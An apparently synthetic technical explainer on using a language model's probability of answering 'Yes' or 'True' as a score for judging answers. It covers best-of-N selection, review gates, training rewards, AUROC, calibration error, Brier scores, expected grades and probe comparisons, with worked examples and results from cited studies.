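# Language model truth-judgment probabilities as verifier scores and training rewards

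## What is a truth-judgment probability, and how can it serve as a score?

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. People mostly use these probabilities to generate text, by having the program pick a token, append it and repeat. They can also use the probabilities to grade an answer, by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and measuring the probability of "Yes" or "True" as the next token. This is the truth-judgment probability, which researchers usually write as P(True).

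A truth-judgment probability, or P(True), takes one short pass through the model to compute, requires no answer key, and carries more information than a bare yes or no. These properties make it an appealing score for choosing among answers, deciding which ones a person should check, and rewarding a model during training. But a score can drift away from what it originally measured when people select on it or train against it, so it helps to be exact about what P(True) measures before using it in these ways.

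The practice grew out of work on grade-school math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. Solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning were therefore labelled correct, a known flaw. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest probability, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A year later, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a pretrained model with no special verifier training whether its own answer was true, and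 named the resulting probability P(True).

### From an answer to a number

Suppose a model, called the generator, is asked "How many minutes are there in a week?" Because its sampling is random, five runs can produce five different worked solutions, some ending in the correct answer, 10,080, and others in a wrong number. A judge, which may be the same model or a different one, then receives the question and one of the solutions, followed by a line such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the wording used in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). The judge need not write anything. A program looks up the probabilities the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" at the position where the reply would begin.

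Suppose that for solution A these are 0.72 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No". The remaining 0.20 lies on other ways of starting a reply, such as "The" or "It". Dividing by the sum of the two verdicts removes that remainder:

P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90

Here are all five solutions, with invented figures. The squared scores come into play further on.

| Solution | Final answer | p(Yes) | p(No) | P(True) | P(True) squared | Correct? |
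|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,080 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.81 | yes |
| B | 10,080 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.64 | yes |
| C | 10,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 | no |
| D | 10,080 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | yes |
| E | 1,440 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.04 | no |

The division can change how solutions rank. Solution B has a higher raw p(Yes) than A only because the judge put more probability on words other than "Yes" and "No" for A. Zhang and colleagues still use raw p(Yes), but they trained their judge to reply with one of those two words, which should leave little probability for anything else.

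There is an equivalent form that appears often in code. Before computing probabilities, the model assigns each token a raw number called a logit, ℓ, and the token's probability is exp(ℓ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. That sum cancels in the ratio, which leaves

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No)))

So the score depends only on the gap between two logits. For solution A the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

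Studies compute this probability in different ways. "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space are separate tokens. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of such variants. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the largest logit among the "true" variants and the largest among the "false" variants. Kadavath and colleagues offered lettered options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probabilities of the letters. Since a model may favour one position or letter, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asks in both orders and averages the results. Such details can affect the score. When Yeom and colleagues changed only the language of the judge's instruction and kept every answer fixed, the score's calibration error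 (defined below) changed by up to 0.04.

### Two quantities that are easy to confuse with it

The probability of an answer's text is the product of the probabilities the generator assigns to each token. It measures how expected the wording is. An answer of ten tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of 0.60, and one of forty such tokens has 0.13, whether or not either is true. Paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" also split the probability that belongs to one fact. Averaging over tokens corrects for length but not for paraphrasing.

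In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared these quantities on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used each score to pick one of four sampled answers, then measured how often a correct pick scored higher than a wrong one. With Google's PaLM 2, this happened 40% of the time for text probability, 50% after correcting for length, and 74% for normalized p(Yes). Asking the model for a verdict does not guarantee a score that beats chance, however, because with GPT-3 the figures were 41%, 42% and 48%.

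Text probability also depends on the prompt before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models the same and changed only the preceding prompt. The average per-token probability of the answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

The other quantity is confidence stated in words, as when a model writes "I am 80% sure". This number is part of the generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that either signal can be trustworthy when the other is not. Stated confidence is also coarse. In an experiment from *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small Gemma model used only eight distinct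 values to state its confidence in 10,705 answers. With so many ties, the score gives little help in choosing between two answers.

### What people do with the score

The simplest use is best-of-N, which draws N answers to one question, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the table, N is 5 and the procedure returns solution A. A verifier score is any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, whether it comes from a prompt or from a specially trained model. If the score carried no information, best-of-N would do no better than a random draw, which here is right three times in five. If the score always ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, best-of-N would succeed whenever the N answers included a correct one.

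A second use is deciding which answers to release. Alves and Vermeersch describe a gate that releases answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Alternatively, the system can abstain. Moon studies a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected value than abstaining exactly when the chance of being correct exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the system would release solutions A and B.

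The score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a common setup in which the generator writes a group of answers to one question and a checker compares each with a reference answer. The update then makes answers above the group's average reward more likely and those below it less likely. Replacing the checker with P(True) removes the need for a reference answer. In the table the average is 0.60, so training would make solution A more likely and E less likely, leave the probability of the wrong solution C unchanged, and make D slightly less likely even though it is correct.

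### Ranking well and being calibrated

A score can put answers in the right order, and its values can match how often answers are right. Neither implies the other.

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out:

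AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the score of a correct answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has three correct and two wrong solutions, hence six pairs. The correct solution wins in five of them and loses only where C (0.60) beats D (0.50), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Calibration concerns the values. A score is calibrated if answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, answers at 0.3 are right 30% of the time, and so on. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

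ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average score|

With two bins, the lower one (scores under 0.5) contains only solution E, which has a score of 0.20 and is incorrect, so the gap between average score and accuracy is 0.20. The upper bin contains the other four solutions. Their average score is 0.70 and three of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.75, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is (1/5)(0.20) + (4/5)(0.05) = 0.08. Five answers are far too few for a serious estimate, and the result depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Yeom and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width.

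The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the table, it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.14, while giving every answer a score of 0.5 would result in 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. If answers of some kind are right with frequency q and their score is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q.

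The sixth column shows the square of every score. Squaring keeps positive numbers in order, so the same five pairs are ranked correctly, AUROC stays at 0.83 and best-of-N still returns A. But the average score drops from 0.60 to 0.42 while 60% of the solutions remain correct, so ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.18 and the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.17. The effect on calibration is clearer in a large set of answers whose scores start out perfectly calibrated. After squaring, answers that are right 80% of the time score 0.64, and those that are right half the time score 0.25. If the original scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ECE would rise from zero to 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17.

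The effect of this change depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores. The gate at 0.75 now withholds solution B, which it used to release. In training, solution C was exactly at the group's average and now falls below it, so training makes it less likely. This happens because training depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

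Raw P(True) from today's smaller open models is not well calibrated. Yeom and colleagues tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks and found average ECEs between 0.27 and 0.37. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a tendency for models to affirm whatever answer they see, right or wrong, which may be one reason for the poor calibration. Moon therefore treats P(True) as a probability of being correct only after a recalibration step has fitted it to labelled answers.

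Such a step maps old scores to new ones along a curve that keeps their order, much as taking square roots would undo the squaring above. It corrects calibration but, as Alves and Vermeersch point out, cannot improve the ranking. Their experiment shows both poor calibration and poor ranking. A classifier reading the Gemma model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.88 with an ECE of 0.22. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 but ranked answers barely better than chance, because the model gave nearly every answer a high number and about 80% of the answers were correct. The classifier's Brier score of 0.16 was no better than that of a constant guess at the overall accuracy, since its calibration error cancelled what it gained by ranking.

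Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment. That seems wrong for a score used to sort answers, because a recalibration curve can correct the values afterwards. But they have a point when the labelled answers needed to fit the curve are missing or come from a different source. When Moon fitted the curve on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, thresholding the recalibrated score at 0.75 worked less well than telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

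AUROC can also mislead, because most studies compute it over answers to many questions at once. Suppose a score reflects only how hard a question is. It gives 0.9 to all ten answers to an easy question, nine of which are correct, and 0.2 to all ten answers to a hard question, two of which are correct. The score is perfectly calibrated and its pooled AUROC is 0.85, but it can't help best-of-N choose an answer because all answers to the same question tie. Best-of-N needs within-question ranking, the ability to order different answers to the same question.

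In real data too, two scores can be about equally good at choosing among answers to one question but differ in how well they separate right picks from wrong ones across questions. Ren and colleagues also had PaLM 2 choose among its four answers side by side, as in a multiple-choice test, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the score. This picked a correct answer 58% of the time, against 59% for normalized p(Yes). Across questions, the letter's probability separated right picks from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for p(Yes).

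## Is a probability-weighted score better than the judge's single verdict?

A judge's single verdict often leaves several answers to the same question tied. Of the five solutions in the table above, the judge is more likely to say "Yes" than "No" to A, B and C. A random pick among those three is correct two-thirds of the time, whereas P(True) ranks A first. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the sampled yes/no verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability and leaves it out of the main comparison, partly because it ties so often.

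The same loss occurs when a judge grades answers on a scale. People usually take the one grade the judge writes, which is typically the most probable grade, or mode. The alternative is a probability-weighted score, also called the expected grade or mean:

expected grade = Σ grade × p(grade)

Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5. For answer X it puts a probability of 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.4 on grade 5. For answer Y it puts 0.6 on grade 4 and 0.4 on grade 2. The most probable grade is 4 for both answers, so the written grades tie. The expected grades are 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 for X and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for Y.

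If a judge can only grade 1 for "Yes" or 0 for "No", its expected grade is P(True). Experiments with scales that have more grades are therefore relevant to P(True), though most of them measure agreement with human preferences, which is a less strict standard than correctness.

In theory, the better summary depends on how error is measured. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the judge's probabilities match how people would grade, the mean has the smallest average squared error and the mode is most often exactly right. For answer Y, guessing the mode, 4, would be exactly right 60% of the time, with an average squared error of 1.60. Guessing the mean, 3.2, would never be exactly right, but its average squared error would be 0.96. Neither result establishes which summary ranks answers better, so that has to be tested in experiments.

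### Where the expected grade came from

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used expected grades to score machine-written summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one grade, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated the verdicts, and that models kept returning whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both problems leave many texts with the same score.

Liu and colleagues' main test compared the scores with human ratings of news summaries, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Switching to expected grades raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 with GPT-4. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell from 0.446 to 0.418 with GPT-4. They attribute the fall to ties, which they say inflate tau for whole-number grades. They may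 be right, but the evidence that the method helps with the stronger judge is still rather thin.

They also couldn't get token probabilities from GPT-4 at the time, so they sampled 20 grades per text and averaged them. Such an average is noisy. Its standard error would be 0.11 grades for answer X and 0.22 for answer Y.

Probability-weighted scores are now common. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses them to rate the alignment and coherence of model responses from 0 to 100, with GPT-4o as the judge. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) treats the weighted sum as the judge's prediction.

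### How much it helps, and why

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) has the most thorough comparison. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) as judges. Each item had a prompt, a preferred response and a worse one. They used 2,985 items from RewardBench, covering chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for favouring the preferred response and half a point for a tie.

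They used three main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades each response separately from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it sees both responses and grades each. In pairwise ranking, it only names the better one. They ran every format with and without a short written explanation before the verdict. Counting four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench separately, this makes 120 comparisons between mean and mode, and the mean won 92 of them. Here are the pointwise accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

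| Judge | Mode, explanation first | Mean, explanation first | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

The gains were especially large in the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code and so comes closest to judging correctness. When the judge gave no explanation, using the mean raised reasoning accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 64.8% to 81.9% for Llama.

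Ties explain nearly all of the overall gain. When the judge gave no explanation, the mode tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean favoured the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, while a tie counts as 50%. For GPT-4o this should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. On pairs where the mode did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate.

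So the mean mostly adds a preference where the written grades show none. This helps only if the judge's slight preferences are right more often than wrong. In RewardBench's category of hard chat comparisons, the small judges often scored below 50%, and 13 of the 28 comparisons that the mean did not win come from that category. When Mistral ranked pairs there after writing an explanation, the mode scored 51.0% and the mean scored 39.3%, which is worse than calling every pair a tie.

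A finer scale did little to reduce ties when the mode was used as the score. With grades from 1 to 99, the mode's tie rate fell from 35% to 24% for Llama but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. Judges assign more probability to round numbers, so the most probable grade tends to be one of the same few values. On MT-Bench, after an explanation, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for each number next to one. Rounding the mean to a whole number produced far fewer ties, on 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

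Probabilities also help when the judge compares two responses. The order of the responses affects its judgment, so Wang and colleagues asked for each comparison in both orders. Suppose a judge gives response X a 0.9 chance of being better when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability still favours X, at 0.65. When Llama wrote an explanation and then answered "better", "worse" or "equal", combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

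They also had GPT-4o rank whole lists of responses. The mean and mode were about equally accurate on this task, but the mean had a much lower squared error. On the Nectar dataset, using the mean instead of the mode reduced the error from 0.155 to 0.048, while accuracy stayed at 80.4%. This is possible because a graded preference can be closer to the truth than an all-or-nothing one even when both favor the same response.

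Wang and colleagues also tried scores that penalize risk. One subtracts from the mean a measure of how far the grades below it fall short:

risk-averse mean = μ − √E[max(μ − grade, 0)²]

where μ is the expected grade. For answer X this gives 4.4 − 0.31 = 4.09, and for Y it gives 3.2 − 0.76 = 2.44, so the possible grade of 2 counts against Y twice. Without an explanation, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. On MT-Bench it rose by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and fell by 0.1 for Llama. These differences are too small to justify much extra complexity.

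A cruder rule uses the first percentile of the judge's grade distribution, so a response gets a low grade if the judge assigns low grades even a 1% probability. For Llama on MT-Bench, this rule reached 79.2%, compared with 71.9% for the mode and 81.5% for the mean.

### Why explaining first narrows the distribution

When the judges graded responses, singly or in pairs, the mean did better without an explanation before the verdict than with one in 30 of 40 comparisons. In the table above, dropping the explanation raises the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by 1.4.

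The likely reason is that the judge computes its grade after committing to one particular explanation. Suppose half of the explanations it might write find a mistake and lead to a grade of 2, while the other half find none and lead to a grade of 4. Across many runs the grades would have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. But any single run would show near certainty, in either a 2 or a 4. In general, the variance of the grade splits into two parts:

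total variance = average variance after an explanation + variance between explanations

One run can show only the first part. Averaging P(Yes) over many written checks also recovers the second, but it uses many more tokens.

Consistent with this account, explanations narrowed the judge's distribution in every format that Wang and colleagues measured, on both datasets. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. The mean was also right less often on tied pairs after an explanation, dropping from 72% to 64% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 60% for Llama.

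Reasoning still helped when small judges had to name the better of two responses. Without it, the mean's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama and from 69.7% to 48.8% for Prometheus. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses in one step is too demanding for these models, so reasoning helps them more than the lost information in the distribution hurts them. Asking for a grade for each response, which also breaks the task into steps, recovered much of the difference. Explanations also helped GPT-4o in some cases, improving its pairwise ranking on MT-Bench by 1.4 points.

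These results show that a short justification from an ordinary model can make its score worse. They are a poor guide to judges that reason at length, because a brief explanation leaves little room to check a calculation. The study also used models from 2024 and one prompt per format.

G-Eval mostly avoids the problem, even though it uses "chain-of-thought". The model writes a list of evaluation steps for each task. The judge then reads this list and replies with only a grade, so it doesn't commit to an opinion about the particular text before grading it.

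### What the mean keeps and what it loses

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that a judge's most probable grade discards information that the probability-weighted mean can keep. If a judge gives probability 1 − ε to grade m and ε to another grade a, with ε below one half, the most probable grade is m for every such ε, while the mean is m + ε(a − m), which changes with ε.

But the mean can also give different judgments the same score. *JudgeMoE* points out that on a scale of 1 to 3, an even split between 1 and 3 has the same mean as certainty in a 2. This can't happen with only two grades, because one probability determines the whole distribution. Taking the mean therefore loses no information for P(True), but it can lose quite a lot on longer scales.

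*JudgeMoE* presents a learned method for combining the verdicts of six small judges into one prediction of the human grade. When the method used only the judges' modes (their most probable grades), its predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.263 with the human grades. The correlation was 0.310 with only their means (their probability-weighted grades) and 0.367 with both, so the modes contained useful information that the means did not. The full method combines the judges' whole distributions before taking a mean. Across 16 pairings of a dataset with a grading scale, its average correlation was 0.039 higher than that of the best single judge.

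*TrustJudge* measures consistency by counting how often a judge's grades for responses conflict with its pairwise comparisons of them. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a grade from 1 to 5, the grades conflicted with the comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. G-Eval's expected grade reduced this to 15.8%, and TrustJudge's version, which uses a 100-point scale and makes the probabilities sum to 1, reduced it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 28.0%, 23.2% and 22.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using an expected grade, rather than from TrustJudge's changes to it.

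However, the measure is biased towards expected grades, because it counts equal grades as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner, and a score with many decimals rarely ties. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. A judge can also be consistent but wrong, because it can make the same mistake in both formats. On mathematics questions, the new method brought no improvement. Averaged over three small judges, 19.4% of pairs conflicted when using written grades and 19.6% when using the new method.

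Expected grades also depend on the scale. *JudgeMoE* compares scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 across 30 combinations of dataset and judge. The mean usually beat the mode, but each of the five scales was best at least once. Over 24 combinations, choosing a scale on separate labelled data gave an average correlation of 0.187 with human grades, compared with 0.181 for always using 1 to 10 and 0.149 for always using 1 to 5. Picking the best scale in hindsight would have given 0.257. The small gain over always using 1 to 10 suggests that a scale's advantage on one sample often doesn't carry over to another. A yes/no question avoids the choice of scale, though its wording still matters.

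### When the probabilities are missing or extreme

Computing an expected grade requires the judge's token probabilities, and some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a scale of 1 to 9. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for grades from 1 to 99 without an explanation, the grades among the top 20 tokens accounted for only about 88% of the probability on RewardBench. Some models also split a number such as 73 into two tokens, so the first token alone does not give the probability of the whole grade.

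An expected grade should be divided by the total probability on the grades, just as P(True) is divided by the total probability on True and False. If a judge puts 0.8 on grade 4 and 0.2 on words that aren't grades, G-Eval's plain sum is 3.2. That is the same score as answer Y's, although the judge had serious doubts about Y and none about this answer. Dividing by 0.8 gives a grade of 4.

With a two-way verdict, one of the two words may be missing from the list. When this happens, *ReGround* (2026), which has a model judge whether a passage helps address a reviewer's comment, uses the probability of the letter the judge wrote. This makes the score slightly inconsistent from one item to the next, but the error is usually small because the missing word can't be more probable than the last token on the list.

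A harder problem is that reasoning can leave the verdict almost certain. When GPT-4o gave a brief explanation before ranking pairs on RewardBench, its rankings had an average standard deviation of only 0.002, and the mean was just 0.2 points more accurate than the mode. If a judge reasons at length and then gives nearly every answer a P(True) close to 0 or 1, many answers are again practically tied, and the order within each group depends on tiny differences in probability.

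How often this happens depends on the judge. *TrustJudge* tests a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. Its written grades conflicted with its own comparisons in 58.8% of pairs. Using the expected grade reduced this to 49.3%, so its probabilities still held some information. But the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B's written grades conflicted with its comparisons in only 29.7% of pairs. The researchers suspect that training on mathematical reasoning had damaged the model's ability to judge, and the expected grade could repair only a small part of that damage.

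## How well does P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones?

A finely graded score can still rank wrong answers above right ones. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how well P(True) separates the two. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, attempted five tasks and then judged its own answers. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and writing short Python functions (HumanEval).

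Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Across four models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, this gap grew with model size. Part of the gap arises because keeping only answers above 0.5 drops many of the hard questions. The 0.5 cutoff can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones even when P(True) ranks them well. With a fixed prompt containing six examples, nearly all of the 52B model's arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, although right and wrong answers still had noticeably different scores. Adding more examples from the task itself improved calibration more than AUROC.

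Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one also helped. For example, before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, the model would see five answers it had sampled: Monroe, Jefferson twice, Adams and Washington. This clearly improved its judgments on the three tasks with short answers, but helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are long. The samples give the model alternatives to compare, but they also show which answer it produces most often, so some of the gain may come from favoring the most common answer.

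Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge the others' answers. Larger models were better judges, and models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This suggests that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge, since the wrong answers it writes tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

These results come from older models that had only been trained to predict text. Today's models are also trained to follow instructions and often to reason at length. Researchers have since measured P(True) on many such models, with much more mixed results.

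### Newer open models on mathematics

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, and then judged its own answer.

Gulati and Wunder compared P(True) with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Each of the judge's attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) produces a list of numbers just before the verdict. They selected the 32 heads whose numbers best separated right from wrong answers in the training data, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. The probe uses the same judging pass as P(True), but training it requires thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task.

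The table gives AUROC and the percentage of all errors that a person would catch by reviewing the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The last column gives the highest percentage possible with any score, calculated from the error rates.

| Model and dataset | Answers wrong (%) | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, probe | Errors caught, P(True) (%) | Errors caught, probe (%) | Maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
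| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 26.3 | 48.7 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 30.8 | 40.2 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 12.0 | 22.7 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 20.0 | 25.4 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 10 |

P(True) ranked answers fairly well for Gemma and Qwen and rather poorly for Llama. The probe caught more errors than P(True) in all six cases, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma on GSM8K, reviewing 5% of answers would lower the error rate among the rest from 6.1% to 4.7% with P(True) and to 3.3% with the probe. The gains on MATH were small partly because there was little room for improvement. Llama got about half of those problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch at most about a tenth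 of its errors. About 79% of the answers that P(True) flagged there were wrong, as were nearly all of those that the probe flagged.

For Qwen on GSM8K, P(True) had the slightly higher AUROC but caught fewer errors. Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that helps explain this. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, then averaging over every possible review budget from 0 to 100% gives

average share of errors caught = w/2 + (1 − w) × AUROC

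AUROC gives as much weight to reviewing 80% of a model's answers as to reviewing 5%, though few people would review 80%.

The probe did much worse away from its training data. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it ranked answers worse than P(True) in five of six cases. For example, Llama's probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.696 for P(True). The exception was Llama's probe trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, which had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.697 for P(True). The MATH runs also used lower-precision weights and allowed longer replies, so the change of dataset may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, P(True) looks like the safer choice when there are no labelled answers from the target task.

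Even in its own domain, the probe may be detecting the judge's opinion rather than correctness. The two usually agree, so a classifier trained on correctness labels could be detecting either one.

A much cruder classifier used seven surface features of the written solution, such as the number of words and digits and the size of the final number. Trained on GSM8K and tested on Llama's MATH answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.771, well above P(True). These features don't measure whether the reasoning is correct, so my best guess is that they correlate with how hard the problem is, and that some of P(True)'s AUROC may also come from problem difficulty.

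### Why a good AUROC may not help choose an answer

The calibrated score from the earlier example was 0.9 for answers to easy questions and 0.2 for answers to hard ones. It couldn't be used to choose between answers to the same question, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.85.

To see where that figure comes from, draw one right and one wrong answer at random from equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The right answer comes from an easy question with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 9/11, and the wrong one comes from a hard question with probability 0.8/(0.1 + 0.8) = 8/9. The score favours the right answer when both of these happen, and ties when both answers come from the same kind of question:

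AUROC = (9/11)(8/9) + ½[(9/11)(1/9) + (2/11)(8/9)] ≈ 0.73 + 0.13 ≈ 0.85

This is as good as most of the P(True) figures in the table.

A score with a poor AUROC can also work well for best-of-N selection. Suppose a judge gives a right answer 0.31 and a wrong answer 0.30 on one question, and 0.71 and 0.70 on another. If right answers keep scoring just above wrong answers to the same question, and the level of the scores on each question is unrelated to accuracy, the AUROC pooled over many questions will be close to 0.5. Best-of-N would still pick a right answer whenever one of the N answers was right.

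Drawing many answers per question doesn't fix the problem if the researchers still pool them. With 1,000 questions and the same mix of right and wrong answers to each, only one right-wrong pair in 1,000 consists of two answers to the same question. If each question has its own score level and its answers' scores differ only slightly, ranking the answers to every question perfectly instead of randomly would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0005.

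Gulati and Wunder's AUROCs compare only answers to different questions, because each question contributes one answer. That suits their purpose, since flagging hard questions is a good way for a reviewer to find wrong answers. But it doesn't show whether P(True) could choose among several answers to the same question.

### Ranking answers to the same question

The most direct evidence comes from Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. They drew 30 answers per question from nine instruction-tuned models, ranging from 2 to 123 billion parameters, on two mathematics datasets and two broader reasoning datasets. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence as 0 or 1 and took the probability of "1" as P(True). They then counted how often the right answer had the higher score:

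within-question discrimination = same-question pairs with the right answer ahead / all same-question pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Questions with an even mix of right and wrong answers count most. A question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while a question with 29 right answers and 1 wrong answer contributes only 29.

Here are the averages over all models and datasets. The calibration error (ECE) and Brier score are computed on answers pooled across questions, after recalibration.

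| Score | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Text probability, corrected for length | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

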